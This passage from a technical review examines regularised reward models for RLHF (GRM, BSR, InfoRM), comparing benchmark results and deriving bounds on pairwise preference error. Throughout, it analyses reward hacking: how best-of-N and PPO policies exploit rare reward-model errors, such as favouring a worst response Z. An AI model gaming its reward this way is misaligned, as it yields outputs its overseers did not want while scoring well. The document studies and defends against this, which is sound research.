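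BSR's sweep looks different because RM-Bench controls for style. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that the rejected response in a hard pair is deliberately longer and better formatted than the chosen one. In an easy pair, the chosen response is longer and better formatted, and in a normal pair the styles match. As described earlier, the highest weight Hong and colleagues tried raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones. It also lowered accuracy on normal pairs by 1.5 points. A reward model that gives less credit for length and formatting would produce this pattern.

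The gain and the losses nearly cancelled in the overall score because RM-Bench weights the three kinds of pair equally. In a mixture of only easy and hard pairs, the same BSR model would lose accuracy if more than 55% of the pairs were easy. Preference data in which better answers are usually also longer and tidier would resemble such a mixture. Whether BSR lowers accuracy therefore depends on which pairs a developer cares about. Maths was the only subject with a steady decline, from 62.1% to 60.1%.

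Hong and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. For the plain model, it rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, which they interpret as overfitting. For the BSR model, it was nearly the same on both, at 33.5 and 33.6. This stability is consistent with lower variance, but BSR did not achieve it by making the hidden states simpler, since on the training data they varied in more directions than the plain model's.

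### GRM variants that lost accuracy

Some versions of GRM did worse than no regulariser. The clearest case combined a linear reward head with a reference-free DPO loss. When Yang and colleagues trained it from Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs, it averaged 61.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the unregularised model. The drop came entirely from the Reasoning category, where accuracy fell from 64.8% to 51.2%, barely better than guessing. The average over the other three categories rose slightly.

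The loss function may be partly responsible. Without a reference model, it compares the raw log-probabilities of two responses, and every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. With β = 0.1 and a log-probability of −1 per token, the loss is about 10 when the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and almost zero when it is 100 tokens shorter. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with a longer chosen response, for reasons unrelated to quality.

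This cannot be the full explanation, because the same loss and head raised reasoning accuracy from 57.9% to 78.8% when the base model was Mistral 7B. With Gemma, switching from the DPO loss to the SFT loss raised it to 77.0%. Changes this large in both directions suggest that reasoning scores depend heavily on the base model or on chance. Yang and colleagues report only one figure for each setting.

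A regulariser can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy in one category. With the default two-layer head and 40,000 pairs, the Gemma version with the SFT loss averaged 66.8% on RewardBench, 2.3 points above the plain model. Its safety accuracy was 9.6 points higher, but its reasoning accuracy was 3.3 points lower. A developer who needed a reward model for mathematics or code would have been better off with the plain model.

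### Do the gains hold in other researchers' tests?

Researchers proposing a new reward model often use GRM or InfoRM as a baseline, but not every comparison is a new test. Duan and colleagues, who build the score from a sparse set of non-negative features, list Gemma 2B results that mostly match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal. One row of RewardBench results for the DPO version of GRM is identical to the row for a different version trained on ten times as much data.

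Their results for Gemma 2 2B, a newer base model, are more informative. The table leaves out their own method.

| Training pairs and method | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40K, plain | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| 40K, GRM with SFT | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| 40K, InfoRM | 73.9 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| 400K, plain | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
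| 400K, GRM with SFT | 78.9 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| 400K, InfoRM | 77.3 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

GRM beat the plain model in all eight comparisons, but its gains on HHH-Alignment were only 1.3 and 1.8 points, compared with 8.4 and 6.4 in the original experiments. The plain model was already much stronger in these comparisons, which left less room for improvement.

With 40,000 training pairs, InfoRM lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on familiar pairs, or about 48 of the 8,000 in the test. It also lost a little on HHH-Alignment at both data sizes, but it gained more than three points on RewardBench, where its accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose from 50.7% to 57.0% with the smaller training set. Miao and colleagues had likewise found that InfoRM's accuracy was almost unchanged on familiar pairs and higher on RewardBench.

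GRM's advantage disappeared on RM-Bench. Duan and colleagues trained models from Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs and measured accuracies of 57.3% with the plain loss and between 56.8% and 57.1% with the three versions of GRM. The SFT version lost 1.6 points on hard pairs and 3.7 on code, and gained 2.2 on easy pairs. The shift between easy and hard pairs is small but goes in the opposite direction from BSR's, so GRM's text loss did not weaken the preference for length and formatting here. BSR did not improve average accuracy when Xie and colleagues tested it on RewardBench.

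Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more critical of GRM in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their own method adds a second head that predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They report that text generation and reward modelling conflict during training, which makes GRM unstable and sensitive to the weight on text generation. GRM scored below the plain model on RewardBench at every weight they tried, from 0.01 to 10. Most of that range lies above 0.1, a weight Yang and colleagues had already found too high. The result at 0.01 is harder to reconcile with the original paper, where that default weight raised the RewardBench average.

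Zhang and colleagues also repeated the policy experiments with the same policy and gold model as Yang and colleagues. For reward models trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, GRM's gold score rose quickly during PPO and then declined, while in the best-of-N test with Gemma it rose slowly and levelled off. In the original experiments, it kept rising in both. A harder test used reward models trained on Skywork's preference pairs but prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma, GRM's gold score still rose during PPO but fell in best-of-N as the divergence grew. With Mistral, neither GRM nor the plain model showed clear signs of exploitation in that test.

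GRM's accuracy gains have therefore held up better than its resistance to exploitation, at least outside RM-Bench. Both groups were promoting competing methods and had less reason to tune GRM than their own models, so these comparisons may understate what GRM can do.

None of them used *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark with unseen, human-written prompts. On it, a reward model must pick the best of more than two responses, which is closer to best-of-N than ordering a pair is. A model that ordered each pair correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the best of four responses only 42% of the time. Small differences in pairwise accuracy could therefore be easier to see on this benchmark.

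### The comparison with image classifiers

Image classifiers are a well-known case in which robustness reduces accuracy. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing every pixel slightly. Training on images altered this way makes the classifier more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

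In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, one feature agrees with the correct label, say, 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. Many other features are each barely related to the label. The average of these weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse that average by shifting each feature slightly. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, so it is limited to 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate δ on ordinary examples is right under attack at most 19δ of the time, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

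More data would not recover the lost accuracy, because the weak features do predict the label. The loss is bias that the developer accepts on purpose. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training could also raise ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, much as GRM did when preference data was scarce.

Length can act like the weak features in a reward model, because it may help to rank ordinary pairs but also be easy for a policy to exploit. A regulariser that reduces the reward for length then removes an opportunity for exploitation, but also some useful information. BSR's loss of accuracy on easy pairs looks like an example of this trade-off.

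The theorem does not apply to reward models. It concerns small changes that leave the correct label the same, whereas a policy writes an entirely new response, which may be better or worse and can differ from an ordinary one by any amount. A reward model can also correct many errors without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs. In the earlier example with three responses, lowering the score of c from 5 to 0 leaves the order of a and b unchanged. Likewise, a reward model can learn to reject gibberish without misordering any pair of ordinary answers. Robustness and accuracy conflict only when the feature that a policy exploits also helps to order ordinary pairs. Adv-RM's slight gain on RewardBench after training on adversarial responses is consistent with this.

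### The missing trade-off curve

Hongyang Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into its error on ordinary images and the share of images it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Their training loss has a term for each, and a weight sets the balance between them. They varied the weight and measured accuracy on ordinary images and under attack each time, which gave a curve showing how much accuracy on ordinary images falls as robustness rises.

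Research on regularised reward models covers only parts of such a curve. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy across a range of values for GRM's weight but ran their policy experiments at the default. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy at four values of BSR's weight, including zero, and trained policies with the 8B reward models at two of them. Duan and colleagues varied the strength of their own regulariser and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, but they also trained policies at only one setting. A weight that lowers accuracy by two points might make a reward model much harder to exploit or no harder at all, and these experiments cannot show which.

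Another weakness of the sweeps is that Yang and colleagues tested values of α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, two of the test sets on which they report GRM's main gains. If they chose the default α from those results, the reported gains are somewhat too high. Choosing α on a separate set of pairs would avoid this.

A basic version of the missing experiment would be feasible for small models. Training each 2B reward model takes about 30 GPU hours, so testing six regularisation weights with three random seeds each would take about 550 GPU hours. Researchers would then run best-of-N against each of the 18 models and plot the gold score against accuracy on held-out pairs from the reference policy.

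## Why is there no guarantee on pairwise preference error?

Neither the experiments nor theory establishes how accuracy changes as a regulariser gets stronger. Nobody appears to have proved a useful limit on how often GRM, BSR or InfoRM orders a pair wrongly. One can prove that a regulariser raises the training loss by only a limited amount, but deriving a limit on pairwise preference error from that requires further assumptions about the judges, the network and the pairs the model will order.

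### How much the training loss can rise

With L for the average Bradley-Terry loss on the training pairs, R for the regulariser and a for the regularisation weight, the GRM loss of Yang and colleagues is

(1 − a) · L + a · R

Suppose that training finds the exact minimum of this sum, where the two parts have the values L_reg and R_reg. Every other setting of the network's weights gives a sum at least as large. That includes the setting that minimises L alone, with values L₀ and R₀:

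(1 − a) · L_reg + a · R_reg ≤ (1 − a) · L₀ + a · R₀

Rearranging gives

L_reg − L₀ ≤ a/(1 − a) · (R₀ − R_reg)

The left side is the rise in training loss, and the bracket on the right is the fall in the regulariser. For GRM, R₀ is the text loss with the best language-model head for the unregularised hidden states. With GRM's default weight of 0.01, a/(1 − a) is 1/99, so if the text loss falls from 15 to 10, the preference loss rises by at most 5/99, or about 0.05. BSR and InfoRM add λ · R to the full preference loss, so λ takes the place of a/(1 − a).

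Real training does not reach the exact minimum. If the final sum exceeds the minimum by ε, the bound on L_reg rises by ε/(1 − a).

The derivation uses no property of R, so the inequality holds even for a useless penalty. The inequality also means that a regulariser cannot bring the training loss below L₀. When regularised models order new pairs more accurately, the improvement must come from better generalisation.

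### From training loss to misordered pairs

If the model orders a training pair wrongly, the loss for that pair is more than log 2 (0.69), its value for equal scores. The loss is never negative, so correctly ordered pairs cannot offset this. The average loss is therefore at least log 2 times the share of misordered pairs, which means that

training error ≤ L / log 2

Suppose that the unregularised loss is 0.50 and the regulariser adds at most 0.05. The bound on the pairwise preference error is then 0.55/0.69, or about 0.79. This is too weak to be useful, because a model that ordered pairs at random would have an error of 0.5. The bound falls below 0.5 only when the regularised loss is below about 0.35.

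No argument from the average loss alone could give a stronger guarantee, because the loss depends on how far apart the scores are and the error depends only on which is higher. If a model misorders 79 of 100 pairs by a gap of 0.001 and gets the other 21 right by a gap of 10, its average loss is 0.55. A model that gets all 100 right by a gap of 0.31 has the same average loss.

A developer also cannot always tighten the bound by training for longer. Suppose that judges choose the better response 75% of the time. A perfect reward model would predict exactly these probabilities and still have an average loss of 0.56, which gives a bound of 0.81. The training loss can fall well below 0.56 only if the network memorises the judges' individual mistakes. The bound also applies to how often the model disagrees with the labels, and the perfect model disagrees with a quarter of them even though it orders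 every pair correctly.

Both inequalities apply only to the pairs in the training set. Extending them to new pairs from the same source requires a generalisation argument, and even that would not cover pairs from a different source, such as pairs of responses from an optimised policy.

### Less reward for the worst response, and a worse order

A regulariser can succeed against an adversarial response and still make the ordering worse. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people prefer A to B and B to Z. The table shows how often the reference policy produces each response and how two reward models score it.

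| | A | B | Z | Pairwise preference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | |
| Scores without regulariser | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Scores with regulariser | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.499 |

The unregularised model ranks the worst response, Z, first. It misorders only pairs of Z and another response, and two independent draws produce such a pair with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. The regularised model correctly ranks Z last but reverses A and B. Two draws produce A and B with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.499, or 0.499. Nearly all the remaining draws give the same response twice, which no model can misorder. Among pairs of different responses, the regularised model misorders 99.6%.

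The regularised model still resists exploitation much better. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.5, the ideal policy produces Z 84% of the time for the unregularised scores and 0.04% of the time for the regularised scores. If A is only slightly better than B, a developer should prefer the regularised model despite its error.

The loss inequality limits how easily training could produce such a reversal. It holds for any comparison model, whether or not that model minimises L. Suppose that all the training pairs compare A with B, and that the labels are correct. Moving the gap from 1 to −0.1 raises the preference loss by 0.43. With a weight of 0.01, the regularised model can have the reversed gap only if its text loss is at least 43 lower than the comparison model's. But moving the gap from 0.05 to −0.05 raises the preference loss by only 0.05, which a fall of 5 in the text loss would offset.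 A regulariser is therefore most likely to reverse pairs that the model barely separates.

The example proves that a lower score for Z does not imply a better order, but it does not show how often the order fails to improve. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would also put Z last, with no errors.

### Scale, shift and sign

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the order of any pair. If the unregularised scores of 2, 1 and 6 become 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06, Z's reward falls by 99% and the pairwise error is still 0.002. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy now produces Z only 0.1% of the time, so the model would seem to have become robust in a test with a fixed KL penalty. But best-of-N would still select Z whenever it was drawn.

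Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount also leaves their order unchanged. Subtracting 6 from the original scores reduces Z's reward to zero, but Z still ranks first.

For this reason, a limit on the size of the scores, or on the reward of one bad response, cannot limit the error. If a reward model orders every pair backwards, multiplying its scores by a small enough positive number will make it satisfy any such limit, but it will still order every pair backwards.

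The penalties in GRM, BSR and InfoRM have an even simpler weakness, because none of them changes when every score changes sign:

- GRM's text loss does not contain the reward head, so the head's output can change sign without affecting it.
- BSR penalises the square of the average score, which is the same for an average of 2 and an average of −2.
- InfoRM's penalty depends on the encoder, while the sign of the score depends on the decoder.

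Changing the sign of the reward reverses the model's preference on every pair but leaves the penalty unchanged, so for any model with a pairwise error of 0.2, there is another with the same penalty and an error of 0.8. We therefore cannot tell from the penalty alone whether a model does better than chance. Any guarantee has to come from the preference loss. The regulariser can at most help what the model learned from the training pairs generalise to new ones.

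Squared error between learned and true scores is a stricter measure than a penalty on hidden states, but it does not track the ordering either. Sriraman and Block prove that squared error and pairwise error are not comparable in general. Rescaling a perfect model can make its squared error arbitrarily large while its pairwise error stays at zero. Conversely, if two responses have true scores of 0.501 and 0.500 and the model swaps them, the squared error is only one millionth, but the order is wrong.

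### What Liu and colleagues prove about policies

The adversarial argument behind GRM does have a theorem in a related setting. Liu and colleagues bound how much less true reward their trained policy earns than a comparison policy of one's choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

[√6 · (1 + e^B)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL] / (4√N)

Here N is the number of preference pairs, B is the largest possible score, and KL is the divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy. The term ι grows with the variety of reward models considered and with the confidence required. C measures coverage by comparing a reward model's error on the comparison policy's responses with its typical error on the preference data, taking the worst case over all the reward models considered.

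The theorem assumes that C is finite, that one of the reward models is exactly right, and that all scores lie between 0 and B. The data need to cover only the comparison policy, so they may contain hardly any bad responses. This makes the theorem more realistic for policies, but it also means the theorem does not limit errors among responses that the final policy rarely produces. For example, a policy that always gives the best answer has no shortfall, even if the reward model ranks all the others in the wrong order.

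The constants matter in practice. Suppose a million reward models are enough to approximate every model under consideration, C is 1, the required confidence is 95%, and the KL term is negligible. With 400,000 pairs and scores between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.11. With scores between 0 and 5, the bound is 177, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5. Reducing it to 1 would take about 13 billion pairs.

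This result applies to a policy chosen against the least favourable reward model. Liu and colleagues need the set of reward models to be convex, or nearly so, to extend the result to the loss they train with. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, but averaging the outputs of two neural networks usually gives a function that no network of the same size computes. GRM departs further from the setting of the result because it replaces the optimal policy in the derivation with a separate language-model head.

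### Theorems about errors in the scores

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to addressing how reward models order responses. They study networks trained on comparisons without a regulariser. They bound the squared error in the scores, with the average score for each prompt fixed at zero. They then use this result to bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by always choosing the top-scoring response.

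The result assumes a fixed, finite set of responses and a true reward that is bounded and varies smoothly with the input. It also assumes that judges compare each group of responses with the rest often enough for the data to determine that group's scores relative to the others.

A further condition, the margin condition, limits the share of prompts for which judges are almost indifferent between the best response and another one. Without it, the regret bound shrinks with the cube root of the squared error, so cutting the squared error to an eighth only halves the bound. As preferences become perfectly clear, the bound becomes nearly proportional to the squared error. Luo and colleagues checked the effect in a simulation with two responses per prompt, where choosing the wrong response is the same as misordering the pair. Regret rose as they replaced more of the clear preferences with probabilities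 between 0.4 and 0.6.

The main obstacle is the amount of data required. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on squared error shrinks as N^(−s/(d + 2s)), where N is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of input dimensions, and s measures the smoothness of the true reward. With s = 1 and d = 10, as in the simulation, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many pairs. With the same smoothness and a thousand dimensions, it takes 2^1002 times as many.

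A bound on squared error does give a bound on pairwise error if few pairs are close. To misorder two responses whose true scores differ by more than t, the model has to get their gap wrong by more than t. The share of pairs with errors that large is at most the average squared error in the gap divided by t². Hence

pairwise error ≤ share of pairs with a true gap of at most t + (average squared gap error) / t²

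We can apply this to a theorem in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The theorem concerns a learner trained on numerical ratings, which fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. It bounds the error after subtracting each prompt's average score, so it allows the true reward to contain any additional term that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose 51,200 prompts have two rated responses each, ratings and learned scores lie between −1 and 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the learner chooses among a million functions. At 95% confidence, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.011, so the average squared error in the gap is at most twice that. With t = 0.5, the pairwise error is at most 9% plus the share of pairs with a true gap of up to 0.5, which would be a useful guarantee.

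The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for a real reward model. It grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the model can represent, which is about 14 for a million functions. A model with two billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many functions that the logarithm is about 22 billion. The bound on squared error therefore exceeds ten million, even though scores lie between −1 and 1. Large networks generalise far better than such counting suggests, but the theorem cannot explain why. Lee and colleagues also do not analyse a penalty on hidden states.

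### When a constraint provably helps

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two language models to find pairs on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees. An appendix gives a small example where restricting a model does improve a guarantee about preferences. The example compares a reward model with a general preference model, which can assign any probability to each pair and so can represent circular preferences.

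There is one prompt with K responses, and judges compare every pair n times. The true probability that response i beats response j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ, where rᵢ and rⱼ are the true scores. The general model estimates each probability from the n judgements of that pair. The reward model estimates a response's score from all its comparisons with the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any pair's probability is at most

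general model: √[log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)]
reward model: √[2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²)]

For K = 100, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.25 for the general model and 0.04 for the reward model. The reward model is guaranteed to order a pair correctly if more than 54% of judges prefer the better response, while the general model is guaranteed to do so only if more than 75% do. The ratio between the bounds grows roughly with the square root of K. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that the general model's actual errors are larger.

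The reward model gains by using each judgement to estimate many pairs, which is safe because true scores exist. If people's preferences were circular, giving each response a single score would force the model to misorder some pairs, however much data it had. Similarly, a constraint on hidden states helps the ordering only if some accurate reward model satisfies it.

The example leaves out what makes exploitation hard to prevent. Judges compare every response equally often, so no response is rare like Z, and there is no network whose hidden states could change.

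### The bound for InfoRM

The nearest theorem for a reward model with a constrained representation appears to be in the appendix of Miao and colleagues' paper. It bounds InfoRM's expected generalisation gap, the difference between its loss on new data and on the training data. The bound depends on how much information the latent representation contains about the text, so a tighter bottleneck gives a smaller bound.

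The theorem addresses the link between loss on training pairs and loss on new ones, which the loss inequality leaves open, but a small gap between the two losses does not make either of them small. If the latent representation contained no information, the reward model would give every response the same score and could not order any pair. Its loss would be log 2 on both training and new pairs, so the generalisation gap would be zero. Miao and colleagues do not derive a limit on pairwise error from the theorem. Dividing the loss on new pairs by log 2 would give such a limit, but it would be as weak as before.

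### Assumptions that would give a guarantee

A better route from loss to error starts by subtracting the loss that even a perfect model would have. Suppose that in every pair, judges choose the better response at least 75% of the time. For a pair at exactly 75%, the lowest possible average loss is 0.56, while a model that orders the pair wrongly has an average loss of at least 0.69. The mistake adds at least 0.13, and it adds more when preferences are clearer. Therefore

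pairwise error ≤ (loss on new pairs − lowest possible loss) / 0.13

If the model's loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, its error is at most 8%. Unlike the log 2 bound, this bound applies to true preferences and is still useful when labels are noisy.

The loss inequality limits how much the regulariser can add to the excess loss. This time GRM should be compared with an accurate reward model. If that model's text loss is 5 higher than GRM's, the regulariser may add 0.05 to the preference loss, which alone allows an error of 39%. If some accurate model predicts text as well as GRM does, the regulariser adds nothing on the training data. Such a model plausibly exists when the network is large, because judging a text and predicting it draw on much of the same knowledge, but nobody has proved it.

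The assumption is easier to satisfy for BSR, because adding a constant to an accurate model's scores can bring their average to zero without changing their order. BSR then penalises only random variation between batches. If the midpoints of the pairs' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average penalty for a batch of 128 pairs is 4/128, or 0.03. With BSR's usual weight of 0.001, this adds only 0.00003 to the loss, and so at most 0.02 percentage points to the bound on error. This is consistent with BSR's nearly unchanged accuracy on familiar pairs.

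The loss on new pairs also has to be close to the loss on training pairs. Theorems that guarantee this for networks of this size tend to give very weak limits, but a developer can avoid the problem by testing on labelled pairs not used for training or choosing settings. GRM with the SFT loss disagreed with 26.8% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback. If those pairs are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives 95% confidence that the disagreement on all such pairs is at most 28.2%. This guarantee is far better than 79%, but it comes entirely from the test and would be just as valid for a model trained without a regulariser.

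The guarantee extends to another distribution only if the original distribution covers it. If no pair is more than C times as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, the error can grow by at most a factor of C. In the example with A, B and Z, the unregularised model had an error of 0.002 on pairs from the reference policy. If every test pair instead compares A with Z, which the reference policy produces with probability 0.001, then C is 1,000 and the bound is 2, which does not limit the error. The actual error is 1. A useful bound for such pairs requires comparisons that include responses like Z, which a penalty on hidden states does not provide.

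## Would a low pairwise preference error prevent exploitation?

A reward model can order almost every pair from the reference policy correctly and still be easy to exploit, because optimisation makes rare responses common. In the example with responses A, B and Z, the unregularised model misorders only 0.2% of pairs. All of these pairs include Z, the worst response, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws. The model gives Z the highest score, so best-of-N selects it whenever it appears. With N = 1,000, this happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

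The table shows how this affects the win rate, which is the probability that the selected response is better than a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half a win.

| N | Chance of selecting Z | Win rate according to the model's scores | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 75% | 74% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 77% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 91% | 28% |

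The true win rate rises and then falls while the apparent win rate keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern of overoptimisation. The pairwise error on responses from the reference policy stays at 0.002.

### How best-of-N magnifies a small error

Sriraman and Block prove a limit on this effect. Best-of-N returns one of its N draws, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The pairwise error can therefore grow by at most a factor of N when a selected response is compared with a fresh draw from that policy. This means the apparent and true win rates differ by at most N times the original pairwise error.

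In the example, this limit is 0.02 for N = 10, where the actual difference is 0.009, and 0.2 for N = 100, where the actual difference is 0.094. For N = 1,000 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

This step, called a change of measure, leads to a bound on the regret, which here means how far the win rate of best-of-N falls short of some better policy's. With ε for the pairwise error, the proof gives, for any positive M,

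regret ≤ (M + N) · ε + E_M + ½ · e^(−N/M)

E_M measures coverage as the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. If the better policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws, E_M is 0.9 for M = 100 and zero for M = 1,000. The last term accounts for the risk that none of the N draws is suitable. Sriraman and Block set M to N/log(1/ε) and state the result, up to a constant factor, as N · ε · log(1/ε) plus the coverage term.

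Suppose the better policy always answers A, which has a win rate of 75%. It gives this answer twice as often as the reference policy, so with M = 2 the coverage term is zero. For N = 10, the regret is at most 0.027, and its actual value is 0.008. The bound is therefore useful when the error is small and N is moderate. With an error of 10%, however, the bound for N = 10 is above 1. The reward models in the experiments described earlier disagreed with a fifth or more of the labels on most test sets. Some of those labels were wrong, but the true errors are probably still far too large for the bound to be informative at the values of N that developers use.

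Sriraman and Block also show that no other way of choosing among sampled and scored responses can do much better in the worst case. For any selection rule, they construct a true reward that differs from the learned one on a small set of responses that the rule seldom picks and the better policy favours. Best-of-N with the right N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. But the right N is hard to find, because it depends on the reward model's error and on how well the reference policy covers good responses.

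### A cap on how likely a response can become

The factor N in the bound comes from the density ratio, which is how many times more likely selection makes a response. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that caps this ratio at M. It draws N responses, keeps the N/M with the highest scores and returns one of those at random.

With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the variant picks at random from the top 100 responses. On average, one of them is Z, so the variant returns Z 1% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-1,000. Drawing a million responses would not change this, since Z would still make up a hundredth of the top tenth. The true win rate stays at about 74%. In general, the regret is at most a constant times

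M · ε + E_M + 1/N

so a larger N can only improve the bound.

The paper describes the variant as provably eliminating reward hacking. The variant stops the damage from growing with N, but Z is still ten times as likely as under the reference policy. The developer also has to choose M, which is as hard as choosing N was before. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where performance does not have to keep improving with N. They also acknowledge that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

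They remark that several earlier remedies, including regularisation in representation space, have no guarantees substantially better than those of best-of-N. The regularisation they mean is a rule by Jinnai and colleagues for choosing among sampled responses at inference, so the remark does not apply to penalties on hidden states during reward model training.

### Rare mistakes with large consequences

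Win rate measures how often a response wins comparisons, not how much better or worse it is. The regularised model in the earlier example ranked Z last but put B above A. Best-of-1,000 with that model almost always returns B, whose true win rate is 25%. With the unregularised model, best-of-1,000 has a win rate of 28%, although it returns Z, the worst response, 63% of the time. The unregularised model therefore has the higher win rate even if Z is dangerous and A is barely better than B.

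A low pairwise error cannot provide a guarantee about expected true reward, which depends on the size of mistakes. For any selection rule, Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the pairwise error is arbitrarily small and the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large. Their proof uses unbounded true rewards.

The loss can be serious even when rewards are bounded. Suppose that one response in a thousand solves a problem and has a true reward of 1. Another one in a thousand contains a subtle flaw and has a reward of 0.1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The reward model's only mistake is to rank the flawed response above the correct one. Two draws from the reference policy produce that pair with probability 0.000002, but best-of-10,000 sampling returns the flawed response almost every time, for a true reward of 0.1 instead of 1. The win rate against the reference policy falls only from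 99.95% to 99.85%, because both responses beat nearly everything else.

Squared error between learned and true scores has the opposite weakness. According to earlier work that Sriraman and Block cite, a small squared error limits the loss in expected reward when the reference policy covers good responses well enough. But it does not ensure that the learned scores rank responses well. In one of Sriraman and Block's constructions, the pairwise error stays at nearly a quarter while the squared error shrinks towards zero.

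They prefer win rate because the size of a true reward may not be well defined when only comparisons are available. This argument is reasonable for judging everyday chatbot answers, but weaker where a few responses could do serious harm, since people can usually tell a slightly worse answer from a dangerous one even if they can't quantify the difference.

### Where the errors are

Real reward models make far more mistakes than the one in the example, and they make them more often on some pairs than on others. Formenti and colleagues measured this with an ensemble of five preference models, each built from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Each learned from about 10,000 pairs on prompts that the others did not see. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the oracle and labelled all the pairs.

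On 37,614 held-out pairs, the ensemble's average prediction agreed with the oracle 75.7% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily as disagreement among the five members grew, from 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The overall figure therefore combines pairs on which the ensemble is very reliable with pairs on which it does little better than chance.

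Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to find unreliable pairs. The Leader aims to write a response on which the ensemble members agree, whatever the alternative. The Follower reads this response and writes an alternative that makes the members disagree as much as possible. The researchers set the disagreement threshold for flagging a pair so that 10% of pairs from the untrained models exceeded it. They then queried the oracle 11 times about each of 1,600 pairs from the trained models and 1,600 from the untrained ones.

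| Share of generated pairs (%) | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and misordered | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Flagged and misordered, with a clear oracle preference | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All misordered pairs | 34.3 | 19.4 |

A clear preference means that more than 80% of the oracle's verdicts favoured the same response. Training more than doubled the share of pairs that were both flagged and misordered, while the overall error rate fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the ensemble had become more reliable on the new pairs, although the search had become better at producing the kind of error it can flag. The overall error rate may have fallen partly because there were fewer near-ties, where a reversal matters little, but the experiment does not establish this.

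Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. The ensemble misordered 29.7% of the flagged pairs from the trained models, compared with about 44% of those from the untrained models, judging by the figures in the table. Optimising for disagreement thus seems to have weakened its link with error, much as optimising for a reward weakens the reward's link with quality.

Another possible signal is how close the average prediction is to 50%. It identified errors better on the fixed set of pairs, but the Follower could exploit it simply by copying the Leader's response. Every member would then predict exactly 50%, which gives the maximum uncertainty without revealing any mistake.

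These experiments used general preference models, which do not give each response a single score, and the oracle may have its own biases. The search targeted disagreement, whereas an ordinary policy is trained to get high scores, so the results show where errors lie but not how quickly a policy would exploit them. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether training on the pairs they found would make the models more robust.

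### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

If errors are unevenly spread, two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies, as InfoRM and a standard reward model did.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, using a synthetic setting where the true reward was known. They found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy optimised against it. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could differ considerably in performance. The strength of the correlation also depended on how they measured accuracy, including which responses they tested on.

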